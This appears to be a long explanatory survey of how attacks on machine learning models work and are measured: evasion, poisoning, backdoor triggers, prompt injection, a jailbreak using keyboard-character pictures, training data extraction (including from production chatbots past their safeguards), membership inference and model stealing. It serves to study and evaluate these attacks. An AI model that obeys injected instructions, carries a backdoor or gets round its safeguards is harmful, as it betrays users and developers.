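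Adversarial training can also fail without any sign in the clean accuracy. Some developers train with the one-step fast gradient sign method to save computing time. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* includes a model trained this way with a larger bound of 12/255. It had 80.23% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. A modified one-step method gave a lower clean accuracy of 71.12% but a higher robust accuracy of 32.13%.

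Formal verification does not depend on any particular attack, because it tries to prove that no change within the bound can alter the model's answer. RobustBench lists a small network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, while the strongest attack on record leaves it with 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, so it is known far more precisely than that of the other models. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and verification is hard to scale to large networks. Randomised smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input, works on larger models and also gives a guarantee, but normally for only some of the inputs.

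As of April 2026, 73.71% was still the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, with 75.28%, but a stronger attack listed on RobustBench lowered that figure to 73.10%. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%, with a clean accuracy of 75.22%. The newest models on both leaderboards date from 2024, so the records may have stood partly because fewer researchers were submitting models.

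More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This estimate is rough, because their best model took only a little over $10^{21}$ operations and they had to extrapolate by a factor of almost a billion.

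They also tested people on the attacked images and estimated that human accuracy is near 90% as well. On about one image in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Those images are not a fair test of a classifier. The human study was small, but if its estimate is right, a model could get a perfect score only by giving some answers that most people would consider wrong.

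### Poisoning and backdoors

In an evasion attack, the attacker must manipulate each input separately, and the model stays unchanged. An attacker who can change the training data can instead make the model learn the error.

Indiscriminate poisoning tries to make the model worse at everything. The simplest method is to add examples with wrong labels, but Vassilev and colleagues note that this may require poisoning a large share of the training set. Researchers measure the attack by the fall in clean accuracy, whether they class it as an attack on availability or on integrity. A developer who monitors accuracy will usually notice the fall.

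Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one input or a few. Suppose the clinic knows it will submit a certain patient's X-ray next month. If it could choose the labels of some training images, it would add several similar X-rays labeled "pneumonia" so that the model learned the wrong answer for that patient. But the hospital's radiologists assign the labels, so the clinic would need a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned image has a label that looks correct. Researchers mostly study this kind of targeted attack.

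Shafahi and colleagues designed a clean-label attack based on what they call feature collision. The attacker slightly alters an image that shows pneumonia so that it produces almost the same numbers inside the network as the healthy patient's X-ray. The change is small enough that a radiologist would still label the image "pneumonia". When the model learns to call the poisoned image "pneumonia", it tends to learn the same answer for the healthy patient.

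Clean accuracy is nearly useless for detecting this attack, as it was for the single spam message. Measuring the attack's success is also laborious, because each poisoned model shows only whether the attack worked on one target. Researchers have to repeat the whole procedure with many targets and report the share of successes. Vassilev and colleagues add that researchers have tested nearly all of these attacks only on images, so the results may not carry over to medical records or text.

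In 2017, Gu and colleagues proposed BadNets, the first backdoor attack. They added a small patch, the trigger, to some training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to other images with the patch. Wenger and colleagues later used physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition, so an attacker would only have to put them on.

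Ordinary training is enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds 100 X-rays of healthy lungs to the hospital's training set, each with a small white square in the corner and the label "pneumonia". Nothing else in these images points to pneumonia, so the easiest way for the training algorithm to lower the loss on them is to connect the square with pneumonia. This doesn't raise the loss on the other training images, because none of them has a square.

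Testing for a backdoor involves measuring the model's clean accuracy and the attack's success rate. If clean accuracy is 92.0% without the poison and 91.8% with it, the difference is well within chance variation for a test set of 1,000 images. To measure the success rate, the tester adds the square to 200 new healthy X-rays. If the poisoned model labels 190 of them "pneumonia", the success rate is 95%. The tester should also show the same images to a model trained without the poison, since a white square might confuse any classifier. If that model labels only 6 of them "pneumonia", the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the effect.

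The hospital can't run this test, because it doesn't know the trigger. Some defences try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that pushes almost any image into one class. Vassilev and colleagues point out that these methods generally assume a fixed pattern, while newer triggers can vary with the image or cover all of it. Other defences look for training images that differ from the rest, which works best when the attacker has poisoned a large part of the data.

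Khaddaj and colleagues found that, without further assumptions, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. For example, a hospital might use one portable scanner mainly for its sickest patients, and the scanner might print a small mark on each image. A model could learn to associate the mark with pneumonia without any attack. The hospital would want to remove this association too, but finding it would not show that someone had attacked the model.

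### Attacks on language models

Evasion and poisoning also work against models that process language. In prompt injection, for example, the attacker places instructions in a web page or an e-mail, and a language model that reads it follows those instructions instead of the user's. But the metrics researchers developed for image classifiers are hard to apply to these models.

Text has no obvious equivalent of $\varepsilon$, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can, and replacing a single word may reverse the meaning of a sentence. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden term in plain English but answered when the term appeared as a picture made of keyboard characters. The two requests mean the same thing but use quite different characters, so a bound on the number of changed characters would have excluded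 this attack, even though developers need to know about it.

Rando and colleagues argue that the field has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate before solving the simple ones. Gradients are less useful for text because an attacker can't change one word into another gradually. Rando and colleagues report that people writing attacks by hand still do better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. If so, a low success rate for an automated attack is weak evidence that a language model is safe.

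It is also harder to decide whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. A classifier's label is either correct or not, but someone has to judge whether a paragraph of text is harmful or misleading, and researchers commonly use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if its content is harmless. A defence may also score nearly perfectly because it filters outputs in much the same way as the judge. Researchers also need to measure whether a defended model is still useful, since a model that refused every request would resist almost any attack. Clean accuracy has no simple counterpart here because people use language models for so many different tasks.

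These difficulties are less serious for some attacks. If an attacker injects an instruction to forward a particular file, a tester can check whether the assistant forwarded it. The success rate is then as clear as it is for an image classifier, although it covers only the instructions tested. Image benchmarks are also clear partly because they impose a bound that real attackers have no reason to respect, as the phishing example suggests.

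Models that accept both images and text are partly vulnerable to the older methods, since an attacker can still change pixels by small amounts. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that optimise one altered image over a set of questions, so that it misleads the model even when the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. Some research suggests that combining images and text makes models harder to attack, but Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks on both at once have succeeded in other studies.

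Poisoning is particularly hard to study in large language models. Researchers can train a small classifier hundreds of times to measure a targeted attack, but a single training run of a large model may cost more than their budget. Developers also rarely publish the training data, so outsiders can't examine it for poison. Many of the most widely used models are available only through an online service, and Rando and colleagues note that companies often update them without saying so. Researchers who repeat an experiment a few months later may therefore be testing a different model.

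## How confidentiality attacks work and are measured

To measure a confidentiality attack, researchers have to check the attacker's conclusions against facts that the model's owner normally keeps secret, such as which X-rays were in the training set. Researchers therefore usually attack a model they trained themselves.

### Membership inference as a guessing game

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training set, as the insurer tries to do with its customer's X-ray. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger draws a training set at random from a large population of records, trains a model on it and tosses a coin. The challenger then picks a record from the training set if the coin lands heads, or draws a new one from the same population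 if it lands tails. The attacker sees the record and its correct label, queries the model, and guesses how the coin landed. An attacker who ignores the model will be right half the time.

The new record has to come from the same population as the training data, because otherwise the attacker might win without using the model. If all the training X-rays dated from before 2020 and all the new ones from after, the attacker could tell them apart by a date printed in the corner. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes language model studies with this problem, which treated text from before a model's cutoff date as members and later text as non-members. The attacks scored well, but they may only have been telling old text from new. In properly controlled games, such attacks often barely beat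 guessing.

The simplest attack guesses that a record is a "member" of the training set if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. This works on average because training lowers the loss on members. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, using another 25,000 as non-members, and the attack was right about 60% of the time. But only 48% of the images in the lowest 1% by loss were members, even though these were the attack's most confident "member" guesses. In the highest 1%, every image was a non-member. A high loss is therefore good evidence that an image was not in the training set, but a low loss may only mean that the image is easy to classify.

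### Comparing models with and without the record

To interpret a confidence of 0.99, the insurer needs to know how confident the hospital's model would be if it had not been trained on this X-ray. The insurer can estimate this with Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, which involves training many comparison models, some with the X-ray and some without it.

Suppose the insurer has a collection of X-rays similar to the hospital's. It trains 200 models on random parts of the collection, and adds the customer's X-ray to the training set of 100 of them. It then asks each model for its confidence $p$ in the correct diagnosis, and converts the answer to a new scale:

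$$\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Confidence values bunch up near 0 and 1, but the converted values roughly follow a bell curve, so a mean and a standard deviation describe each group of models well. Say the models without the X-ray average 2.2 on this scale, which is a confidence of 0.90, and the models with it average 4.6, which is 0.99. The standard deviation is 0.8 in both groups. The hospital's model returns 0.99, or 4.6. The insurer divides the height of the "with" curve at 4.6 by the height of the "without" curve:

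$$\Lambda = \exp\!\left(\frac{(4.6-2.2)^2}{2 \times 0.8^2}\right) \approx 90$$

The observed confidence is about 90 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training set. For an easy X-ray, however, the two groups might average 4.7 and 4.5. A result of 4.6 would then be midway between them, so the ratio would be 1 and the insurer would learn nothing from the same confidence of 0.99.

The insurer guesses "member" if the ratio exceeds a threshold, and raising the threshold makes false accusations rarer. The attack takes a lot of preparation, because the insurer has to train new models for each X-ray or batch of X-rays it wants to check. Carlini and colleagues also tested a version that takes less computation. It uses only models trained without the record, which the attacker can train in advance, and it found at most 20% fewer members at the false-positive rate they used for the comparison.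 The attacker's collection has to resemble the real training set but doesn't have to overlap with it.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an attack examines 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. It correctly names 20 of the members and answers "non-member" for everyone else. It is right about those 20 and all 1,000 non-members, so 1,020 of its 2,000 answers are correct. That is 51%, barely better than chance, yet the attack has exposed 20 people with certainty. Another attack might also reach 51% by doing very slightly better than chance on everyone, but its user could not be confident about any one person.

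Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of members the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. In the example, the first attack has a true-positive rate of 2% at a false-positive rate of zero. Researchers usually fix a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and report the true-positive rate at that level.

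This changes which attacks look dangerous. The table shows results from Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10, including those for an earlier attack that makes confident guesses only about unusual images.

| Attack | Overall accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Unusual images only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
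| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The least accurate attack found more members than two attacks that were about six percentage points more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the likelihood-ratio attack found 27.6% of members at the same false-positive rate.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can be too high for a real attacker, because members may be much rarer than in the guessing game, where they make up half of the records. If the insurer checks 10,000 customers and only ten of them were in the training set, an attack with the CIFAR-10 rates would correctly identify about one member and wrongly identify about ten other customers as members. The same attack would be far more useful to somebody who already knew that half the people on a list had been patients at the clinic.

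Overfitting is also an imperfect guide to the danger. Carlini and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack at low false-positive rates than their models for ImageNet, a larger and harder image collection, even though the CIFAR-10 models overfit less. Both kinds of model labelled all their training images correctly, but test accuracy was 90% for CIFAR-10 and 65% for ImageNet. The gap between training and test performance may still be a useful warning for a single type of model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between the attack's success and the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. A developer can monitor this ratio without running an attack, but it is an average, so it can't show which patients are at risk.

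### The differential privacy bound

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is private, for the same reason that a failed evasion attack doesn't prove that it is robust. Differential privacy gives a guarantee against every possible attack on membership, including attacks nobody has thought of. It limits how much any one training record can change the distribution of trained models. Training is partly random, so the same data can lead to many different models. Let $A(D)$ be the model that results from training on data set $D$, and let $D'$ be a data set that differs from $D$ in one record. In the definition that *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) uses, training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible results,

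$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions. This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ that bounds pixel changes in evasion attacks.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let $D$ contain the customer's X-ray, let $D'$ contain some other X-ray in its place, and let $O$ be all the models for which the insurer would guess "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, state the result as

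$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

Applying the definition to the models for which the insurer would guess "non-member" gives a second limit, which *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) combines with the first. With $\delta = 0$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the lower of the two limits is:

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible share of members found |
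|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, no attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find more than about three members in a thousand. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the first formula gives almost 300%, which rules out nothing, and the second rules out almost nothing. Researchers can also use the bound in reverse, to infer a minimum $\varepsilon$ from an attack's results. The likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the training method it attacked cannot have an $\varepsilon$ below $\ln 84 \approx 4.4$ with a negligible $\delta$.

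A large $\varepsilon$ does not mean that an attack will succeed, because the guarantee covers the worst possible case and the analysis used to calculate $\varepsilon$ often overestimates it. Erlingsson and colleagues describe a simple classifier whose $\varepsilon$ was 8,421 under a basic analysis but 10 under a more refined one. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a simple attack identified 7.8% of the classifier's training examples, which by the bound implies an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.44. The true value therefore lies between 0.44 and 10, and a better attack or a better analysis could narrow the range.

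The usual way to get such a guarantee is to change how the model is trained. For each batch, the algorithm computes a separate parameter adjustment for each example, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The size limit prevents any one patient from moving the parameters far, and the noise hides whatever influence is left. But the noise also hides some of what the model should learn. In experiments by Erlingsson and colleagues, a classifier with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 reached only 14% of the training accuracy of an ordinary one. That share rose to 71% with an $\varepsilon$ of 10 and 92% with an $\varepsilon$ of 100, but the formal guarantee is worthless at 100.

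### Memorisation and training data extraction

In membership inference, the attacker already has the record. Training data extraction recovers the content of records that the attacker may never have seen. Extraction is a particular concern for language models because the text they generate may come straight from the training set.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Training rewards it for giving a high probability to the tokens that actually came next, and a model could do this perfectly by memorising every document. Some memorisation is harmless or even necessary, since a model has to remember how to spell. To separate such cases from a leaked phone number, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, call a string extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation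 of some opening text. An extractable string is "$k$-eidetic memorised" if it occurs in at most $k$ training documents. A small $k$ excludes spellings, which occur in millions of documents, but still covers a private phone number that occurs in only one.

They attacked GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They had it generate 200,000 pieces of text in each of three ways, then used membership inference to find the pieces most likely to come from the training set. A high probability alone was a poor sign of this, because the model also gave high probabilities to dull text, such as the same phrase over and over. So they looked for text to which GPT-2 gave a much higher probability than another measure would suggest, such as how well an ordinary file compression program could shrink the text. Repeated phrases compress well, but a random-looking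 web address does not, so if GPT-2 gives that address a high probability, the address was probably in its training set.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues checked 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that might be memorised training text, partly with OpenAI's help, and found that 604 were. The best combination of methods yielded 67 memorised outputs from 100 candidates. Most of the memorised text was of little interest, such as news headlines and software licences, but 16 examples contained the contact details of private individuals. Some strings appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 had hardly overfitted, with a training loss only about 10% below its test loss, so many people would have expected it to leak no training data.

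The number 604 depended on how much text the researchers generated and how many candidates they checked by hand. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, attacked models whose training data were public, which let them check candidates by computer. They extracted over 30 million different 50-token training sequences from one of these models, GPT-Neo 6B, by generating 500 times as much text as in their standard test of a billion tokens. As with robust accuracy, the result depends as much on the effort behind the attack as on the model.

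Researchers who know the training data can test more directly by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it continues with the next 50. Most tests of this kind count only exact matches, which misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* for which the measured probability of an exact continuation was zero, but the probability of a continuation within five small edits was 86%. Text with such small errors is still recognisable and can still expose private information, such as a patient's name.

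### Membership inference on language models

The likelihood-ratio attack is hard to run on language models because it needs many comparison models. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of them, with between 10 million and one billion parameters each. These models are small by current standards, but they were trained on far more text than those in earlier studies.

They report the attack's success as the AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. When they trained models on a typical amount of text and showed them each document once, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters but 0.553 for the largest one, so bigger models were not always easier to attack. The attack worked better when the training text was repeated. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass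 through its training set. When they trained it with two passes over half as much text, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744.

The AUC is also an average, so it can be low even if the attack identifies a few people with confidence. But when Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 documents that the attack considered most likely to be members of one training set, only 713 were members, so more than a quarter of the attack's best guesses were wrong.

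They then tried to extract the 713 members that the attack had correctly identified, and failed. Even the most exposed of them had a probability of only about 1 in 100,000 of coming out word for word on any one attempt. To have a 90% chance of getting it at least once, an attacker would need

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.9)}{\ln(1-10^{-5})} \approx 230{,}000$$

attempts, even with the correct opening text. This is less surprising than it may seem. Suppose training on a letter raises the probability that a model will write it from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-35}$. An attacker with good comparison models might detect the change, since the letter has become 100,000 times as likely, but the model will never write the letter in practice. Testing for membership inference is therefore a poor substitute for testing for extraction.

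### Recovering books

Current models can memorise texts much longer than the 50 tokens used in the standard test. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) examined models whose parameters anyone can download. Memorisation varied widely between books and between models. It was especially high in the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which appear to have memorised most of several books and all of a few.

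Companies that offer a model only through their own service can add safeguards against reciting training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and measured how much of the rest they could recover. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards to extract text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini or Grok.

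These percentages are conservative in one respect. Ahmed and colleagues counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order, then divided the number of matching words by the length of the book. They needed a strict standard to rule out coincidence, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the training data contained. Detailed summaries and short quotations, however many, add nothing to the score.

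In another respect, the results are skewed towards high recovery. Ahmed and colleagues tested thirteen books, most of which they chose because an open model had memorised them heavily, and they mainly report the best run for each. Even so, most attempts recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between the models, so the four percentages cannot be used to rank them. All four models are more than a year old, and the results don't show how much text could be extracted from their successors.

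The text of a famous novel is not secret, and the companies' main worry here is copyright. Many copies and quotations of such a book are online, so a model may be trained on the same sentences many times. It is much less likely to reproduce a whole hospital letter that appears only once in the training data. The GPT-2 attack is better evidence about that kind of record, since some of the strings it recovered came from a single document.

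### A language model with a privacy guarantee

Google trained one language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025), its technical report, describes a one-billion-parameter model with a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and a $\delta$ of about one in ten billion. Google tested the model on roughly a million training samples, giving it 50 tokens from each and checking the next 50. A continuation counted as memorised even if up to 10% of it differed. Google found no memorisation, whereas every earlier model in the same family had memorised some text.

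The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person or fact. Google's data pipeline could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats every copy as a separate record. If a letter appeared in seven sequences, the standard calculation would multiply $\varepsilon$ by seven for the letter as a whole, from 2 to 14. A guarantee with an $\varepsilon$ of 14 provides practically no protection, although the test results suggest that the real risk is much lower than the guarantee allows.

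Training VaultGemma with differential privacy weakened its performance. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.24, while a non-private Google model of the same size scored 39.75. On HellaSwag, in which a model has to pick a sensible ending for a description, the scores were 39.09 and 61.04. Google likens VaultGemma's performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the lost knowledge may be what differential privacy is designed to remove, because the training algorithm treats a fact that appears in only one document the same way as a private detail.

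### Recovering a model's parameters

Differential privacy protects the training records but not the model. The clinic that wants the hospital's classifier could copy it just as easily if the hospital had trained it with perfect privacy for its patients.

For a simple model, the clinic can recover the parameters exactly. Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the sum to a probability. With two features it is

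$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)}}$$

The attacker doesn't know $w_1$, $w_2$ or $b$, but can choose $x_1$ and $x_2$ and see $p$. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

which is an ordinary linear equation. Three unknowns need three equations, so three queries are enough:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Output $p$ | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Conclusion |
|---|---:|---:|---|
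| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | $b = 0$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_1 = 1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | $w_2 = -2$ |

The attacker now has the whole model and can compute its output for any input without querying it again. Extracting a model with 10,000 features this way would take 10,001 queries.

The attack gets harder if the service returns only a label. With these weights, the model returns "positive" whenever $x_1$ is greater than $2x_2$. But a model with weights of 2 and −4 would return the same label as this one for any input, so the attacker could not tell them apart with any number of queries. The attacker could still find where the label changes and build a model that always gives the same diagnosis as the original, though not necessarily with the same confidence.

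Some services return more than a confidence value. For example, a hospital might show doctors which parts of an X-ray influenced the diagnosis by returning the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to each pixel. In the example above, the gradient at the origin is $(0.25, -0.5)$. Dividing it by $p(1-p) = 0.25$ gives both weights from one query. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, review 25 studies of attacks that use such explanations. In one study, an attacker copied a network for reading handwritten digits to 95% accuracy with ten gradient queries, while the same result took 1,000 queries with labels alone. An attacker who steals the explanation produced for another person may also be able to work out some of that person's private data.

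### Copies that behave alike

A deep network has far too many parameters, in too many layers, for the clinic to recover them by solving a few equations. There is also no single correct set of parameters to find, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, reorders the parameters without changing the function the network computes.

If the clinic only wants a model that gives similar answers, it does not need the parameters. It can train a substitute model on the diagnoses it buys from the hospital. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, found that the large majority of research on model extraction concerns attacks of this type. Other attacks try to recover the architecture or the developer's training settings, which can also be valuable.

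Researchers measure how good a copy is by its accuracy or its fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test images that the copy labels correctly. Fidelity is the share to which it gives the same label as the original, right or wrong. Suppose the hospital's model and the copy are both 92% accurate on 1,000 test images, so each makes 80 errors. The copy's fidelity is 100% if it makes the same errors as the original, but only 84% if the two err on different images, because they then disagree on 160 of them. The clinic mostly cares about accuracy, since it would welcome a copy that corrected some of the hospital's mistakes. An attacker who wants to use the copy to prepare evasion attacks cares more about fidelity.

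The number of queries an attacker needs depends largely on what data they already have. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, distinguish attackers with data like the original training set, with other data from the same field, with unrelated data, and with no real data at all. An attacker without data has to generate artificial images and learn from the model's answers which are useful. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, such an attacker needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with gradients, and 20 million to reach 92%. At one cent per image, 2.5 million queries would cost $25,000, and a clinic might do better to spend that money on radiologists. A clinic with its own archive of X-rays would need far fewer queries.

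These numbers are hard to compare across studies. Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and concluded in 2025 that only a small fraction of the attacks were comparable, because the papers made different assumptions about the attacker's data and knowledge. For example, high accuracy after few queries may just mean that the attacker started with data very close to the original training set. Many papers also reported only some of the relevant measures.

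The hospital can make copying harder by rounding its confidence values, limiting the number of queries or watching for unusual ones. According to the 2023 survey, attackers can get around many of these defences, and others work only under specific conditions.

### Copying language models

Developers often use knowledge distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of one of their own larger models, to get similar performance at a lower running cost. An outsider can use the same technique on somebody else's model. For a language model, the outsider sends in a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to produce them.

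In 2026, leading AI laboratories said that others were copying their models through their interfaces in this way on a large scale. Outsiders can't easily check such statements, because the evidence is in the laboratories' own query logs. Even the laboratories may see only that a group of accounts sent millions of similar questions, not whether anybody trained a model on the answers. It is also hard to measure how much of a suspected copy's ability came from the original. Two language models can answer a question correctly in different words, so there is no simple equivalent of fidelity. The developer may also have trained the suspected copy on many other sources.

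Distillation copies a model's behaviour, but an attacker can also recover some of a large language model's parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this with models that OpenAI offered through its public interface. Their attack targets the last layer, which turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token that could come next. The vocabulary is usually much larger than this list. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens but only 1,000 internal numbers. Each set of 50,000 scores is then a weighted sum of the same 1,000 patterns, and the last layer's parameters determine those patterns. An attacker who collects more than 1,000 sets of scores will find that any further set is a combination of earlier ones. This reveals how many internal numbers the model uses, and the sets together reveal the last layer, except for a change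 of coordinates that can't be determined from the outputs.

The last layer is only a small part of such a model, and an attacker could not run a copy of the model with that layer alone. The other layers stay secret, and no one has a comparable method for recovering them from a large language model's outputs.

An attacker who breaks into the developer's servers and steals the model's parameter file gets an exact copy without any queries. This is ordinary computer intrusion, and the same defences that protect other valuable files apply, such as access controls and encryption. The consequences may be hard to reverse. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the law currently protects models as trade secrets, so an owner may have no legal means of protecting a model once it has leaked.

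## Where integrity and confidentiality affect each other

A clinic that has copied the hospital's classifier can use the copy to save on fees and also to attack the original. Because the clinic knows the copy's parameters, it can compute gradients and use them to alter a healthy patient's X-ray until the copy classifies it as pneumonia. It can then submit the altered X-ray to the hospital. If the hospital's model makes the same mistake, a confidentiality attack has made an integrity attack possible.

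### Copying a model to fool it

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried this on commercial online services. Their attacker sees only the label for each query, without confidence values, and doesn't know the model's architecture or training data. For the main test, they had the company MetaMind train a classifier on 50,000 handwritten digits, then attacked it from the outside.

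The attack starts with very few images. In one version, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked MetaMind's model to label them, and trained a substitute network on the answers. The substitute then helped them choose further queries. For each image $x$ that the service had labelled $y$, they made a new one:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_y(x)\big)$$

$F_y$ is the substitute's score for the label $y$, and the step $\lambda$ was a tenth of the brightness range. The substitute's output varies most in this direction, so it needs more labelled examples there to match the service. When they added random noise instead, the substitute did not learn. They sent the new images to the service, retrained the substitute on the larger collection and repeated the procedure. Six doublings took the collection from 100 images to 6,400.

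The copy labelled only 67% of test digits correctly, while MetaMind put its own model's accuracy at about 95%. But when Papernot and colleagues altered 10,000 test digits to fool the copy, MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of them. A second copy, whose training started from 150 digits in the standard test set, was 81.20% accurate, and 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled MetaMind's model. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples they were given.

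These changes were large, moving each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, compared with about 3% in the usual tests on colour photographs. People can still read the digits, which are almost black and white to begin with, but a radiologist would probably notice such a change in an X-ray. Smaller changes worked much less often. Against a digit classifier the researchers trained themselves, about 22% of the adversarial examples succeeded when pixels could move by 25% of the range, and 85% when they could move by 50%.

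### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example transfers if it was made for one model and also fools another. The linear model from the discussion of evasion shows how this can happen. It has 100 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and a healthy patient's X-ray scores +2. Suppose the attacker has a copy in which 95 of the 100 weights have the right sign. The attacker moves every feature by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the copy's score. In the original model, 95 of these moves each lower the score by 0.025, and the other five each raise it by 0.025. The score falls by $90 \times 0.025 = 2.25$, to −0.25, and the label flips.

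If only 80 signs were right, the score would fall by 1.5 and the label would stay the same. To change the label, the attacker would have to move each feature by slightly more than 0.33, compared with slightly more than 0.2 for someone who knows the true weights. A worse copy therefore requires a larger change, which a person is more likely to notice. A copy with only 50 correct signs would be useless because the moves would cancel out.

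Papernot and colleagues attribute transfer between deep networks to similar decision boundaries, and they found that the gradients of the copy and the original were correlated. A copy can have a similar decision boundary without being very accurate. In a test on traffic signs, adversarial examples from a copy with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two copies with 71.42% accuracy. Transfer also works between different kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that a deep network or a logistic regression model can serve as the copy for every technique it studied except decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple questions.

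Transfer is a problem for any defence that works by making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, because the attacker can compute gradients on the undefended copy instead. Papernot and colleagues report that their attack got past defences that had previously made adversarial examples harder to create.

### Poisoning the data to expose a patient

An integrity attack can also help the insurer find out whether its customer's X-ray was in the training set. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can add a few examples to the training data once, and afterwards can only query the finished model. To attack an image classifier, the attacker adds several copies of the image in question, all with the same wrong label, and then runs membership inference as usual.

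The insurer needs the model to behave as differently as possible depending on whether the hospital used the original X-ray. Adding copies with the correct label would not achieve this, because the model would memorise the X-ray and be confident about it either way.

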